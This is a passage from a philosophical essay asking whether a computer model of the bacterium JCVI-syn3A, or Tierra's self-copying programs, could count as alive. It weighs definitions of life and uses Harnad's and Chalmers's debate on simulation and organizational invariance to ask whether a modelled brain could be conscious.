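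The catalyst in von Kamp's original model is a maker that the system doesn't make, which Rosen says an organism cannot contain. The extended model produces its catalysts, and it runs on an ordinary computer. A follower of Rosen could object that the rule by which catalysts act is still part of the program and no modelled cell produces it, but a bacterium doesn't produce the laws of chemistry either. Rosen's argument therefore doesn't show that a cell is beyond computation. This doesn't establish that the modelled cell is alive, since a program could represent closure perfectly without having a physical body that makes and repairs itself.

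### The capacity to evolve

NASA's working definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Darwinian evolution requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit some of the variations, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The word "chemical" excludes all software, but if we set it aside, we can ask whether the evolution requirement would also exclude a modelled cell.

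The Illinois model does not meet definitions of life that require evolution. Each run follows a single cell until it has divided. Random draws made the 50 simulated cells differ, but they all started with the same genome and never competed for sugar. A real bacterium sometimes miscopies its DNA and passes the mistake on to its descendants.

Modellers could add mutations and let the daughters go on dividing, but each simulated cell cycle takes about 300 processor hours. Ten rounds of division starting from one cell require 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 cell cycles, which would take about 307,000 processor hours, or 35 years on one processor. The program would also have to work out how each mutation changed the cell's chemistry, whereas at present the modellers supply the reaction rates. Tierra already evolves, although it represents almost nothing of a cell. By this definition, if the word "chemical"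 is dropped, Tierra is a better candidate for life than the modelled bacterium.

A real cell that cannot reproduce is a problem for the definition. Suppose a mutation leaves a bacterium unable to divide. It has no prospect of evolving, but it still takes in sugar, makes proteins and repairs its membrane. Microbiologists often count a bacterium as viable only if it can found a colony. Although this is a practical way to count cells, it is a poor reason to call this one dead. Most neurons in an adult human brain will never divide again, yet they are alive. Dorin and Boden both use the example of the mule, which is usually sterile, and Dorin adds people past the age of having children.

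One could reply that evolution applies to populations, so an individual is alive if it belongs to a line that has evolved. The sterile bacterium would then qualify, but the modelled one would not, because its genome came from a data file rather than a parent. Boden objects that this puts a condition for being alive outside the organism. The definition also leaves it unclear whether a mule is alive, since mules are not a self-reproducing species. Dorin imagines a cell that forms by chance in the same state as a cell with ancestors. It would surely be alive too. If so, whether a thing is alive depends on its present make-up and not its history.

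The sterile bacterium is alive even though it doesn't evolve, so the modelled cell's failure to evolve cannot be what prevents it from being alive.

### Lists of typical features

Many textbooks define life by a list rather than a single criterion. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, distinguishes lists of material ingredients from lists of characteristics. A modelled cell has none of the ingredients, since it contains no actual DNA, protein or lipid. The characteristics typically include using and storing energy, keeping internal conditions stable, responding to stimuli, growing, self-replicating and evolving.

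How many items on such a list the modelled cell satisfies depends on whether represented features count. The modelled cell doubles in volume and divides, in the sense that numbers representing one cell come to represent two, but the computer itself neither grows nor divides. Boden observes that one can argue that every item on her own list except metabolism is abstract. Reproduction, for instance, becomes self-copying, which a string of code can do as literally as a bacterium can. Supporters of strong artificial life use this argument to conclude that software can be alive, although Boden suspects that they are wrong about some of the items.

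The lists also don't specify how many features are enough. A mule may be unable to reproduce and a frozen spore may have no active metabolism, yet nobody calls either dead. Someone could ask why a program can't also lack metabolism and still count as alive. Boden's answer for the spore is that it keeps the potential to metabolize when conditions improve. A saved run of the cell model has only the potential to compute again. But this answer assumes that metabolism is especially important, and a bare list gives no reason to rank one feature above another. Dorin notes that people who propose such lists are often the first to admit that the lists are incomplete.

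### Where the verdict depends on the definition

An ordinary growing and dividing bacterium is alive under all of these definitions. The Illinois model as it stands clearly qualifies only under the weakest sense of metabolism, which also includes screensavers.

Definitions of life differ on whether a better program could be alive. If life requires the upkeep of a material body, autopoiesis in physical space, or a chemical system that can evolve, adding detail to the model will not make it alive. Without the words "material", "physical" and "chemical", the modelled cell becomes a serious candidate, and programmers could fix its remaining faults by letting the membrane form from the modelled lipids alone and by adding mutations.

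Some definitions of life handle the hard cases better than others, so the theorist Howard Pattee, whom von Kamp quotes, was too pessimistic in thinking that neither evidence nor logic could decide whether a computer can be alive. He thought the answer depends entirely on how much abstraction one accepts. Defining life by metabolism in Boden's third sense includes the sterile bacterium and the mule, and also the spore if the potential to metabolize is enough. It excludes the screensaver and Walter's robots. These results are a good reason to prefer this definition, under which the modelled cell is not alive. But all the clear examples of living things come from the chemistry of one planet, so they cannot show that life always requires chemistry.

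## The case that software can be alive, and where its organisms would be

Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who coined the phrase "artificial life" and organized the field's first workshop in 1987, saw the lack of known organisms from beyond Earth as a reason to make new kinds. He argues in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* that biologists who know only one kind of life can hardly tell which features are essential to life and which are shared by all organisms on Earth only because they have a common ancestor. New kinds of organisms would provide a comparison. The field's Strong Claim, as he calls it, is that people will eventually build life itself, not only models of it.

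Langton argued in 1992 that any definition of life broad enough to cover all known organisms will also cover certain classes of computer processes, so we will have to accept that those processes are alive. The philosopher Eric Olson quotes this argument in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (1997).

This claim is false as it stands, because Boden's definition of life by metabolism covers no software but does cover every known organism, as long as a dormant spore's potential to metabolize counts. Langton could object that a good definition would not mention matter, as hers does. But he would need a separate reason for leaving matter out, since his argument about "any definition" doesn't provide one.

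Langton later conceded part of the point. He accepts that a thing can metabolize, grow, reproduce and respond to stimuli, as organisms typically do, without being alive, just as a thing can be black without being a raven. He thinks that machines lack a purpose of their own, because people assemble a machine from existing pieces for their own purpose, whereas an organism comes from the growth and division of another organism. But he also thinks people can build machines that reproduce and evolve by themselves, and he expects the machines' descendants to acquire their own purposes.

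### How programs reproduce and evolve in Tierra

Tierra is the best-known attempt to create life in software. Its creator, the biologist Thomas Ray, wanted to synthesize life rather than simulate it. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning that it can evolve structures nobody designed or foresaw. He doubts that people will ever agree on a definition that allows for life without carbon, so he states his own without arguing for it.

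Tierra's organisms are short programs in a block of computer memory that Ray calls the soup, which has room for 60,000 instructions. Their language has 32 instructions. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself.

To copy itself, the ancestor first measures its length. It searches for the four-instruction patterns that mark its beginning (1111) and end (1110), subtracts one address from the other, and reserves a free block of memory of the resulting size. It then copies its instructions into the block one at a time and executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor, and the copy starts to run. The first replication takes 839 steps. Later ones take 813, because the ancestor doesn't need to measure itself again.

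Mutations come from random errors that Ray built into the system. About one bit in the soup flips for every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying flips bits more often, at one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about one in 12 to one in 31 of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. Some instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, for example by adding two instead of one.

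The programs compete for memory and processor time, which Tierra allocates in small slices to each program in turn. When the memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward. A program that copies itself quickly and with few errors therefore tends to leave more offspring before the reaper removes it, without Ray having to specify which programs should win.

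Some of the results surprised Ray, including programs he calls parasites. The ancestor's copying procedure begins with the pattern 1100. If one bit flips, the pattern becomes 1110, the same as the end marker. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying procedure and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra allows programs to read and run one another's instructions, though not to overwrite them, so the short program may find a copying procedure in a neighbour and use it to copy itself. These parasites usually appear within the first few million steps. Later Ray found programs that resisted parasites, and others that took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead.

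Langton (1996) argues in *A Dynamical Pattern* that evolution in Tierra is the same process as biological evolution, though the evolving entities are made of different stuff. Many biologists would say that Tierra only simulates evolution, but Langton is right, because its strings of instructions vary, their copies inherit the variations, and some strings leave more copies than others.

The fact that Tierran programs evolve does not show that they are alive. Chain letters also evolve, since people copy them with small changes and some versions are passed on more often, yet nobody thinks a chain letter is alive. Ray could reply that readers copy a chain letter, whereas a Tierran program copies itself. But a Tierran program does nothing without a processor to run it, and Ray treats the processor as part of the environment. A chain letter's readers could be treated the same way. Ray's definition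 also excludes a bacterium that cannot reproduce, which is clearly alive.

Chu and Ho's *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007) found no convincing example of a living system in a computer and no conclusive argument that there could never be one. This still seems right for Tierra.

### Digital organisms and modelled cells

Ray offers the ancestor as a new kind of living thing. It does not represent any bacterium, so it cannot represent one inaccurately. The Illinois model represents an existing bacterium, JCVI-syn3A, and the modellers judge it by how well its numbers match measurements of that bacterium. The philosopher Mark Bedau similarly writes, in a survey of artificial life, that many models in the field are meant to generate new and very simple instances of lifelike phenomena, not to represent known organisms.

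Sober would class the Illinois model as an aid to theorizing. In *Learning from functionalism* he compares this use of computers to using pencil and paper or a slide rule, and considers it uncontroversial. Population geneticists have used computers this way since the 1960s without anyone thinking the machines were alive.

As Silverman and Bullock explain in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, "artificial" can describe either a real thing that people have made or an imitation. Artificial light is real light, whereas artificial lime flavouring only resembles the taste of lime. Ray claims that the life in Tierra is artificial in the first sense. The Illinois team doesn't need to claim this for its model, which can be an excellent model of a cell without being one, just as a computer model of light doesn't have to shine. Silverman and Bullock also point out that physicists can explain why lamplight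 and sunlight are the same thing. Biologists have no comparable theory of what an earthly organism and a digital one would have in common.

If Tierra's programs were alive, the modelled cell would be a better candidate for life in one respect. Life would then not require carbon chemistry, so nobody could dismiss the modelled cell merely because it is software. But the best evidence that Tierra's programs are alive does not apply to the modelled cell. A Tierran program reproduces by copying its string of instructions into a second part of the memory, which is real copying, whatever else it may be. When the modelled bacterium divides, the memory comes to describe two cells instead of one, but this only represents a division.

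Ray's own standards would exclude the modelled cell. He complains that the organisms in most simulations of evolution are data structures that lack the mechanism for their own replication, so the simulator has to copy them. The Illinois model has the same limitation, because routines written by the modellers extend the modelled chromosome, which is not itself a program that the computer runs. The modelled cell also fails Langton's condition about purposes, because each run begins with a cell the modellers assembled from data and ends when that cell has divided, so no lineage starts.

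The contrast is imperfect because Tierra's processors are themselves simulated. Ray worried that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could become viruses that would be hard to eradicate, so he confined them to a virtual computer. He remarks that to the real computer they are only data, like the text in a word processor. Copying the programs still produces real copies, just as copying text does.

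Someone who thinks that life consists in intricate organization, like that of a cell's chemistry, might also prefer the modelled cell because Tierra's ancestor is far too simple. The ancestor has 80 instructions, 48 of which only serve as markers, and it has no membrane, no proteins and nothing like a cell's chemistry. But on this view, the modelled cell is alive only if it has that organization and doesn't just represent it.

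### Simulation, realization and the virtual furnace

Sober's paper compares strong artificial life with functionalism about the mind. According to functionalism, a state is pain because of its causes and effects, such as injury and avoidance, not because of the material in which it occurs. An octopus could then be in pain even though its brain is very different from ours. Strong artificial life extends this idea from minds to organisms.

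The comparison makes it plausible that more than one material could support life, but it doesn't show that a program could be alive. People can make a mousetrap out of wood, steel or plastic, but a program that represents a mousetrap doesn't catch mice. A supporter of strong artificial life also has to show that being alive is more like adding, which a program can actually do, than like catching mice.

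In 1989 Pattee distinguished simulating a thing from realizing it, which is much the same as instantiating it. According to Binghamton University's lecture notes, he held that no simulation, however good, is a realization. But he suggested that organisms that emerged in an artificial environment might count as realizations if they could make measurements, which here means sorting features of their environment into categories.

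Readers understandably disagree about Pattee's position. Olson lists him among those who gave guarded support to the idea that programming can create life, while Bedau counts him among its critics. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee later puts Tierra among models of life and evolution that leave out elementary physical laws altogether. The measurement test is also hard to apply. A Tierran program searches the soup for a pattern and acts differently depending on whether it finds one, which is a simple kind of sorting, but a thermostat sorts temperatures in much the same way.

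Harnad, the clearest opponent, describes computation in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994) as the manipulation of symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The shapes are arbitrary, so any meaning they have comes from people who interpret them, as with the words in a book. He thinks a virtual organism is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot, since both are only symbols that people can interpret as the real thing.

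He develops the point with a virtual forest fire. If engineers connected the program to devices that produced the sight, sound, smell and heat of a fire, visitors might be fooled. But nothing would burn, and there would still be no forest fire, because a forest fire happens to trees and can spread to other trees.

At a robotics meeting in Flanders, Langton asked Harnad to imagine a program that encoded all the conditions on the early Earth and then evolved life exactly as it happened, up to and including their conversation. Every property of real life would have a counterpart in the program, and if Harnad pointed to a difference, the program could include that too. Langton asked how Harnad could then deny that the virtual organisms were alive.

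Harnad agreed that such a program was possible in principle, but he compared it to a perfectly accurate book about life. Somebody would still have to interpret its symbols, whereas real organisms are alive however anyone interprets them. He suspected that people attribute life, but not fire, to programs because they can see that a virtual fire isn't burning but can't directly observe whether something is alive.

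This argument works well against the modelled cell. The four bits that change when a modelled molecule breaks down could just as well count theatre tickets, so they are about molecules only if someone interprets them that way. The argument works less well against Tierra, where programs literally reproduce, because a string of instructions gets copied whether or not anyone thinks of it as an organism. But Tierra's programs metabolize only by analogy, which does depend on interpretation. Ray says that organisms use energy to organize matter and that his programs similarly use processor time to organize memory. However, processor time is not energy, and the programs do not build their own hardware from it.

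Harnad would count a synthetic species as alive, whatever it was made of, if its members could eat natural organisms, be eaten by them, and survive and reproduce among them. He offers this as a rule of thumb rather than a definition, which is sensible, since organisms from another planet might be unable to eat anything on ours. Neither Tierra's programs nor the modelled cell comes close to passing this test.

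### What a computer organism would be

Olson complains instead that people who claim to have made living things in a computer have not explained what those things are. Suppose a programmer points at a pulsating shape on a screen and says it is alive. Is the living thing inside the computer? What is it made of, and why can't it bite anyone? Such questions are easy to answer about an elephant. Olson considers four answers for software.

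One view is that the organism is pure information. It would be like a computer program in the sense of what a company copyrights, rather than any particular copy. Olson objects that pure information never changes, whereas living things grow, metabolize and die. Damaging a disk changes the copy on it, but not the program. Calling a program alive would be like calling the species of Indian elephants a living thing, rather than the individual elephants.

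He adds that real elephants also conform to complicated patterns of information. If a pattern in a computer can be alive, so can an elephant's pattern, and then there are two living things where we thought there was one, the pattern and the physical animal that eats 300 pounds of vegetation a day. So if patterns can be alive, we should expect each living pattern to have a corresponding living physical thing, and we then have to ask what that thing is in the computer.

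The modelled cell makes the problem worse. If two laboratories run the Illinois program with the same starting values and the same random numbers, both runs go through exactly the same states, so there is only one pattern. But two bacteria that were exactly alike would still be two bacteria, and one could die while the other lived. The pattern also covers the whole run, so it includes the division after 105 minutes of modelled time but doesn't itself divide.

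A second answer is that the organism is a piece of the computer's hardware. Olson finds this the most defensible view, although he admits that it sounds fantastic. A bacterium consists of lifeless atoms that a special chemical activity unites into a living thing. Perhaps a sufficiently complex electrical activity could do the same for some of the metal and silicon in a computer. The result would be a spidery object that one could see and weigh. It could move only by taking over more of the hardware or giving some up. It would die when the program stopped, leaving a corpse of metal and silicon.

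This answer avoids Harnad's objection, because hardware doesn't need anyone to interpret it. But it fits the modelled cell badly. The Illinois simulation runs on two graphics processors, so the organism would have to include parts of both. If the team simulates fifty cells one after another on the same processors, then either the same silicon has made up fifty organisms in turn, or one organism has died and come back 49 times. Also, a bacterium builds itself from matter it takes in, while the silicon was there before the program started and will still be there when the processors are doing something else. Even if the hardware were alive, it would be an unknown kind of electronic organism, not a bacterium, and the fact that its numbers describe a bacterium would not be what made it alive.

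The organism could also be a physical process, the electrical activity that running the program causes. But Olson argues that an elephant is not a process. Its metabolism is something that happens to it, and does not weigh five tons or have floppy ears. If a process in a computer could be alive because of its complexity, the elephant's metabolism would be alive too, and again there would be two living elephants. He concludes that a living process would in any case require a living material object, which in this case would be the hardware.

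I would not expect everyone to accept this, since some philosophers of biology think that organisms are processes.

They think the process is the only elephant there is, but they still have to say which processes are alive. For the modelled cell, the candidate is an electrical process that takes up to six days, uses mains electricity and ends with the same hardware it started with. A bacterium's life takes 105 minutes, uses sugar for energy and ends with two bacteria. The two processes have little in common unless one counts what the electrical process represents.

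### Alive inside a simulated world

The remaining answer is that the organism lives in a different universe with its own laws of nature, not in the computer room. The picture on the screen shows events in that universe. Olson finds this idea in the work of Steen Rasmussen, who wrote in 1992 that an artificial organism perceives a reality that is as real for it as ours is for us. Langton similarly claims that some computer processes have to be considered alive "with respect to those universes" in which they occur.

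Olson compares such programs to novels. He thinks it absurd to claim that Tolkien's writing *The Hobbit* created a planet of rock, inhabited by elves and goblins, and that the book is a true record of what happened there. That would make novelists gods, morally responsible for everything their characters suffer. Besides, no novel is detailed enough to pick out a single possible world, and some novels contradict themselves, so they could not be true of any world.

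Programs do differ from novels in this last respect. Conan Doyle wrote some 1,200 pages about Sherlock Holmes, but they don't settle what Holmes would have done in a case Doyle never imagined. The Illinois program can calculate what the modelled cell would do with half as much sugar, even if nobody has ever tried it. Olson replies that detail doesn't make a description true of anything. If anything, a more specific description is less likely to be true. He challenges anyone who thinks programs create worlds but novels don't to find some other difference between them.

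A running program also differs from a story in that its earlier states cause later ones. The state that represents a shortage of ATP causes the computer to enter the state that represents a stalled reaction, whereas the sentence in which Holmes picks up his pipe does not cause the next sentence. This causal activity gives a reason to think that something real corresponds to the modelled cell. But the activity takes place in the computer, so what corresponds to the cell is the hardware or its electrical activity, not a cell in another universe.

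Hofstadter's dialogue about the Turing test contains a more sympathetic version of the idea, one that does not need another universe. The students discuss a simulated hurricane, and Pat makes the usual objection that it isn't a real hurricane. The reply is that anyone who looks for wind and rain in the computer room is looking from the wrong place, because the simulated rain soaks the simulated streets and the simulated people in them, even if it doesn't wet us.

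In *Reality+* (2022), his book about virtual worlds, Chalmers argues that if we discovered we had always lived in a simulation, we should conclude that rain is real and consists of bits in a computer. The same reasoning applies to life. Langton mentions Edward Fredkin's idea that our universe is an artefact inside a computer in another universe. If Fredkin is right, the bacteria in our laboratories are computed, and they are surely still alive. So being computed cannot by itself prevent a thing from being alive.

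This is a good argument, but it gives only limited support to the claim that the modelled cell is alive. Even if our universe is a simulation, every difference between the bacterium in the dish and the modelled cell remains. The bacterium still takes in sugar and makes more bacteria out of it, and the modelled cell still does not. The argument does support the claim that whether something is alive can depend on which world's standards are used. The programmers of our universe might deny that our bacteria are alive by the standards of their world, while we rightly call them alive by the standards of ours. In the same way, the modelled cell might be alive by the standards of the simulated world and not by those of the laboratory, without contradiction.

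Seth objects that a simulated storm can feel wet to a simulated person only if simulated people feel things, which is the point in dispute. The story about the storm presupposes that computation is sufficient for experience, so it can't be used to support that view. Chalmers has other reasons for thinking that a simulated person could be conscious, but they have to be judged separately.

Seth's reply doesn't seem to extend to life. Being wet is different from feeling wet, and rain makes a rock wet even when nobody notices. Being alive doesn't require an observer either. Bacteria were alive for billions of years before anyone could study them, and most people think a bacterium feels nothing. So someone can say that the modelled cell is alive inside its simulated world without assuming anything about experience.

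However, the defence is also less convincing without an observer. If the simulated storm contained conscious people, its world would exist for them, and it would be wrong to treat their suffering like that of characters in a novel. The Illinois model contains one bacterium and its immediate surroundings but no observer, so "alive inside the simulation" may mean only that the program represents the cell as alive, just as the stories represent Holmes as a detective. Adding a simulated biologist who announced that the cell was alive would not change this, because the announcement would also be something the program represents.

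A modelled brain would be different, because if it were conscious, it would be its own observer. There would then be a fact about what things were like for it, whether or not anyone outside took the simulated world seriously. But Seth's reply applies fully here. Describing how things seem to a modelled brain can't show that it is conscious, because the description assumes that things seem some way to it.

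## Which properties a simulation shares with the thing simulated

A simulated storm does not wet the computer room, and a simulated stomach does not digest food. But a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess, and a calculator program really adds. To judge whether a modelled brain is conscious without assuming the answer, we need to know what distinguishes the first two cases from the last two, and which group consciousness belongs to.

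Opponents of conscious computers tend to mention only examples like storms and stomachs, whose simulations don't make anything wet or digest food. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) concluded that nobody could create a mind just by designing a program, because the machine would also have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain. But a system can often share a property with something without duplicating the whole thing, so it is still an open question which of the brain's causal powers matter for consciousness, and whether a running program could have them.

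The rule that a simulation is the real thing whenever its product is information works for calculators, chess players and storms, but it doesn't settle whether a simulated brain is conscious. A calculator produces a number and a chess player produces a move, which are both information that can be sent by post or telephone, so a simulation of either is the real thing. A storm produces rain, so a simulated storm is not a real one. The rule doesn't help with consciousness because pain is not something a brain sends out, and a machine could print "ouch" whether or not it felt any pain.

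### The same organization in water and electricity

Chalmers gives a more general answer, based on an abstract machine called a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list with one entry for each of its parts. A rule for each part sets its next value from the current values of all the parts and any input. A physical system implements the automaton if it divides into separate parts, one for each entry, and these parts reliably cause one another to change as the rules specify. Normally each part should occupy its own region of space.

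Suppose an automaton has three parts, A, B and C, each with the value 0 or 1, and takes no input. Its rules are

A′ = 1 − C, B′ = A, C′ = B.

At each step, B takes the value A had, C takes the value B had, and A takes the opposite of the value C had. Starting with all three at 0, the automaton goes through six states and returns to the first:

000 → 100 → 110 → 111 → 011 → 001 → 000.

The two remaining states, 010 and 101, lead to each other and never occur in this sequence.

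Someone could build this automaton from three water tanks, A, B and C, counting a full tank as 1 and an empty one as 0. Once a minute, floats in the tanks work the valves, so that B fills if A was full and drains if A was empty. C responds to B in the same way, but A fills if C was empty and drains if C was full. Someone could also build it from three electrical relays that follow the same rules a thousand times a second.

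A motor-driven drum that switches three lamps on and off in the same order would not implement the automaton, because the lamps have no effect on one another. If somebody set the lamps to 010 by hand, the drum would go on to its next entry, whereas the tanks would change from 010 to 101. A pointer that moves among eight positions, one for each combination of values, would not implement the automaton either. Even if it always moved to the right position, it would have only one moving part instead of three that interact, so it would implement only a simpler machine whose states are single labels. Chalmers prefers combinatorial automata because they capture how a system's parts interact as well as the order of its overall states.

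The tanks and relays share a pattern of interaction among their parts, which Chalmers calls causal organization or causal topology. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. His examples of such changes include moving a system, stretching it, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

A commenter in *Re: Chalmers on Computation*, from an online discussion that included Harnad, points out that stretching a system might disturb the timing of its interactions. If a longer pipe made B respond to A a minute late, B would no longer follow its rule, and the system's organization would change. Slowing all the parts equally would preserve that organization.

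The tanks and the relays both return to their first state after six steps, so doing this is an invariant. Returning after six minutes and holding water are not. Adding is also an invariant, because anything with a calculator's organization adds. So is choosing chess moves, although playing a game also requires an opponent. Chalmers makes a similar qualification about knowledge, which depends partly on the world outside the head, since nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't.

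Most properties, like digestion, are not invariants, he says. Hurricanes need wind and air, and a tube of toothpaste stops being one when it is filled with peanut butter instead. Flying is not an invariant either, because an aeroplane on the ground has the same causal organization but is not flying.

In his master's thesis, *The "Human Mental State Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False*, Piper (2011) objects to the aeroplane example on the grounds that a grounded plane has lost the pattern of airflow that makes flight possible, so its causal organization has changed. The objection is reasonable if the air counts as part of the system. But one could build an electronic system with a part for each small volume of air and each section of wing, all affecting one another in the same pattern. This system would have the organization of a plane in flight without ever leaving the ground,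 so Chalmers's concession about flying still holds.

### Why consciousness is a harder case than adding

Chalmers claims that mental properties are invariants, and he defends this separately for two kinds of mental property. Psychological properties, such as learning and belief, consist in what a state does in the system. A system learns, roughly, when past events change its later behaviour in suitable ways. Systems with the same organization therefore share these properties, except for anything that depends on their surroundings.

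Phenomenal properties concern how it feels to be in a state. Chalmers doubts that anyone can define them by what the state does, so he uses a separate argument for them, in which silicon chips gradually replace a brain's neurons.

Consciousness differs from adding even if Chalmers is right that the right organization is sufficient for a mind. Someone who knows that a machine has a calculator's organization can't sensibly ask whether it also adds, because there is nothing more to adding. But someone could know the complete organization of a modelled brain and still sensibly ask whether it feels anything. In a note added in 2011, Chalmers explains that the right organization is sufficient only given the laws of nature. On his view, a system with a brain's organization and no consciousness is possible in the broadest sense, but the laws of our world rule it out.

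The calculator and the chess program therefore give little support to the idea that a modelled brain would be conscious. They show only that organization is enough for properties that consist in organization, not that a law of nature connects organization with experience. The storm example can't rule out such a law either.

### Whether life is an organizational invariant

Applying the test to a cell does not require settling what consciousness is. The Illinois model divides JCVI-syn3A into tiny cubes. A hypothetical machine could have one electronic part for each cube, with each part's possible states corresponding to the possible contents of its cube. If the parts affected one another in the same pattern as the contents of the real cubes do, the machine would have the cell's causal organization at that level of detail, but no DNA, protein or lipid.

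Real chemical concentrations vary continuously, whereas each part of the machine simulating them has a finite number of states. Chalmers thinks this makes no important difference to minds, since random noise in biological systems would swamp the effect of a difference in, say, the tenth decimal place. The same seems true of a bacterium, whose molecule counts fluctuate constantly.

When the bacterium builds a ribosome, matter from outside the cell becomes part of a new object. When the machine simulates this, some of its parts change from states that represent "no ribosome here" to states that represent "ribosome here", but no new object appears. In simulated growth, parts that represented the surrounding liquid come to represent the cell. After the simulated division, the machine has the same parts it started with.

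Chalmers defines causal organization using combinatorial-state automata, which have a fixed list of parts. Such an automaton can represent the making of a new part only as a change in the state of existing parts. That is enough to model a calculator, which doesn't make its own components. But a model of a cell loses metabolism in Boden's strict sense, because the machine doesn't build its own body. Chalmers's concession about digestion applies almost directly here, because digestion is one way of obtaining the materials for metabolism.

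Someone who thinks that life is a pattern would say that the machine is alive because it has the pattern. This view is consistent, but it makes life a property that the simulation shares with the cell by definition. It also treats building a body as inessential to life, although every known kind of organism builds one.

It doesn't follow that life needs carbon, let alone DNA. If chemists replaced every enzyme and lipid in a cell with some unfamiliar substance, and the resulting cell still took in raw materials and made more of itself, it would be alive on Boden's definition. So life could exist in many materials without being an organizational invariant.

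### The exchange between Harnad and Chalmers

Harnad thinks consciousness may be like pumping in this respect. In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, he distinguishes between mirroring a causal structure formally and having it. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the structure of a circle perfectly, but it isn't round. A computer running a model of the solar system has a causal structure because it is a physical object, but that structure is the structure of electronic hardware, which obeys different differential equations from orbiting planets.

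He also explains why people see this so easily for planets and hearts but not for minds. A brain produces behaviour, has internal activity such as the firing of neurons, and feels. Other people can observe the behaviour and the firing, but only the brain's owner can observe the feeling. Anyone can check that a modelled heart moves no blood, but if a modelled brain behaved normally and felt nothing, nobody outside it could tell.

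Harnad's own position, "dynamism", is that *some* physical process beyond the computation may be necessary for consciousness, perhaps one that other materials could also support. He leaves open "neuralism", the view that consciousness requires the brain's own chemistry. He also doubts that a program could produce all of human behaviour. A robot would need sensors and moving parts, which, like wings, are not computational, and he suspects that sensing and moving occur throughout the brain rather than surrounding a core that only computes.

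Chalmers (2012), in *The Varieties of Computation*, replies that Harnad's contrast applies to abstract computations but not to their implementations. Unlike an equation on a page, a running computer has components that act on one another, just as the float in one tank opens the valve of another. Chalmers accepts that "causal structure" has a richer sense that includes the biological nature of the components, and that a computer lacks the causal structure of a stomach in that sense. But he needs only the neutral sense, which leaves out the components' biological nature and in which a stomach has an organization that other things could share without digesting.

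Harnad and Chalmers agree about planets, hearts and stomachs, and the circle doesn't help Harnad against a running program. They still disagree about whether consciousness depends on anything beyond organization. Chalmers argues that it doesn't, mainly because if material mattered, changing it could radically alter someone's experience without that person ever judging that it had changed. He finds this implausible but not logically impossible, and he calls his case "not entirely conclusive".

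Harnad's explanation of why people go wrong also gives his own side reason to be cautious. If the absence of feeling in a modelled brain would be invisible, Harnad can't observe it either. We know that a modelled heart doesn't pump because we can look for moving blood, but we have no comparable way to look for feeling in a modelled brain. For most of his paper, he claims only that feeling *may* be a dynamical property. That possibility is enough to show that Chalmers hasn't proved his conclusion, but not that a modelled brain would feel nothing.

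### Medium-independent and medium-dependent properties

Piper makes a similar distinction in different terms. A property is medium-independent if its causal role doesn't depend on the physical properties of whatever carries it. The number seven has the same role in a sum whether someone writes it, says it or only thinks it. Digestion is medium-dependent, because it requires substances, such as enzymes, that can break down food. Piper argues that computation is medium-independent and consciousness is medium-dependent, so no computation is sufficient for consciousness.

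Piper defends the controversial step about consciousness in two ways. He first argues that a person's experience is unified and undeniably real, so its subject must be a concrete object and not an abstraction. Since concrete objects affect the world through their physical properties, he concludes that consciousness depends on its medium. Piper concedes that critics could accuse this argument of begging the question, and that he treats several disputed assumptions too briefly.

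It also has a more specific fault, because a property can belong to a concrete object without depending on that object's material. The water tanks are concrete, and each change in them has a physical cause. Yet they return to their first state after six steps, and so do the relays, so this property is medium-independent. Even if every conscious subject is a concrete object, it remains open whether the subject could be made of silicon.

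Piper's second argument is empirical and concerns the brain's electrical fields. Researchers can alter people's experiences by applying magnetic fields to their heads. The brain's electrical activity takes place in a watery medium that conducts well, whereas engineers design chips to keep stray fields small so that components don't interfere with one another. He concludes that consciousness depends at least partly on fields that present-day chips can't reproduce.

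But magnetic stimulation also changes when neurons fire. The experiments Piper cites therefore don't show whether the fields matter in themselves or only because they affect the firing. In the second case, the fields are part of the brain's causal organization, and a sufficiently detailed automaton could have parts that play the same role. To support Piper's conclusion, researchers would need a case in which the fields changed, the pattern of interaction stayed the same and experience changed anyway. It is hard to see how an experiment could establish this, because a subject whose pattern of interaction stayed the same would give the same reports.

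He makes a parallel argument from fractal structure, the repetition of similar patterns at many scales, which is common in nervous systems but much less so in chips. The studies he relies on suggest that fractal activity accompanies consciousness. Their findings are again compatible with the view that consciousness depends on the pattern rather than the material.

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for the same conclusion more recently in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He holds that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution, not the program it ran. In his view, computation is a description rather than an intrinsic physical process, and it depends on an experiencing agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. Like Harnad, he doesn't restrict consciousness to living things.

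In the tank example, a person did decide to call a full tank 1 and an empty tank 0. The water's depth varies continuously, and someone else could have drawn the line at half full. But the floats open the valves whether or not anyone has labelled the tanks. Lerchner has to show that the interaction among the parts, and not just the naming of their states, depends on an observer. Otherwise Chalmers can accept that people choose the labels and still say that the organization is there.

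Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, call the idea that minds don't depend on a particular substrate a debatable metaphysical hypothesis rather than a scientific fact. That is fair, but it is equally true of the opposite idea, because no experiment has compared two systems that share a brain's causal organization and differ only in material.

### The premise the cell cannot supply

The argument from analogy is missing the premise that consciousness is not an organizational invariant. A lifeless cell model doesn't establish that premise. It shows that life can be lost in simulation because living things build themselves out of matter, but whether feeling also requires something that a simulation lacks is a separate question.

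A defender of the argument could generalize from many cases, including the cell. Storms, furnaces, planets, hearts, stomachs and cells all lose their characteristic properties in simulation, and even Chalmers thinks that most properties are not invariants. Perhaps we should therefore expect consciousness to be lost as well.

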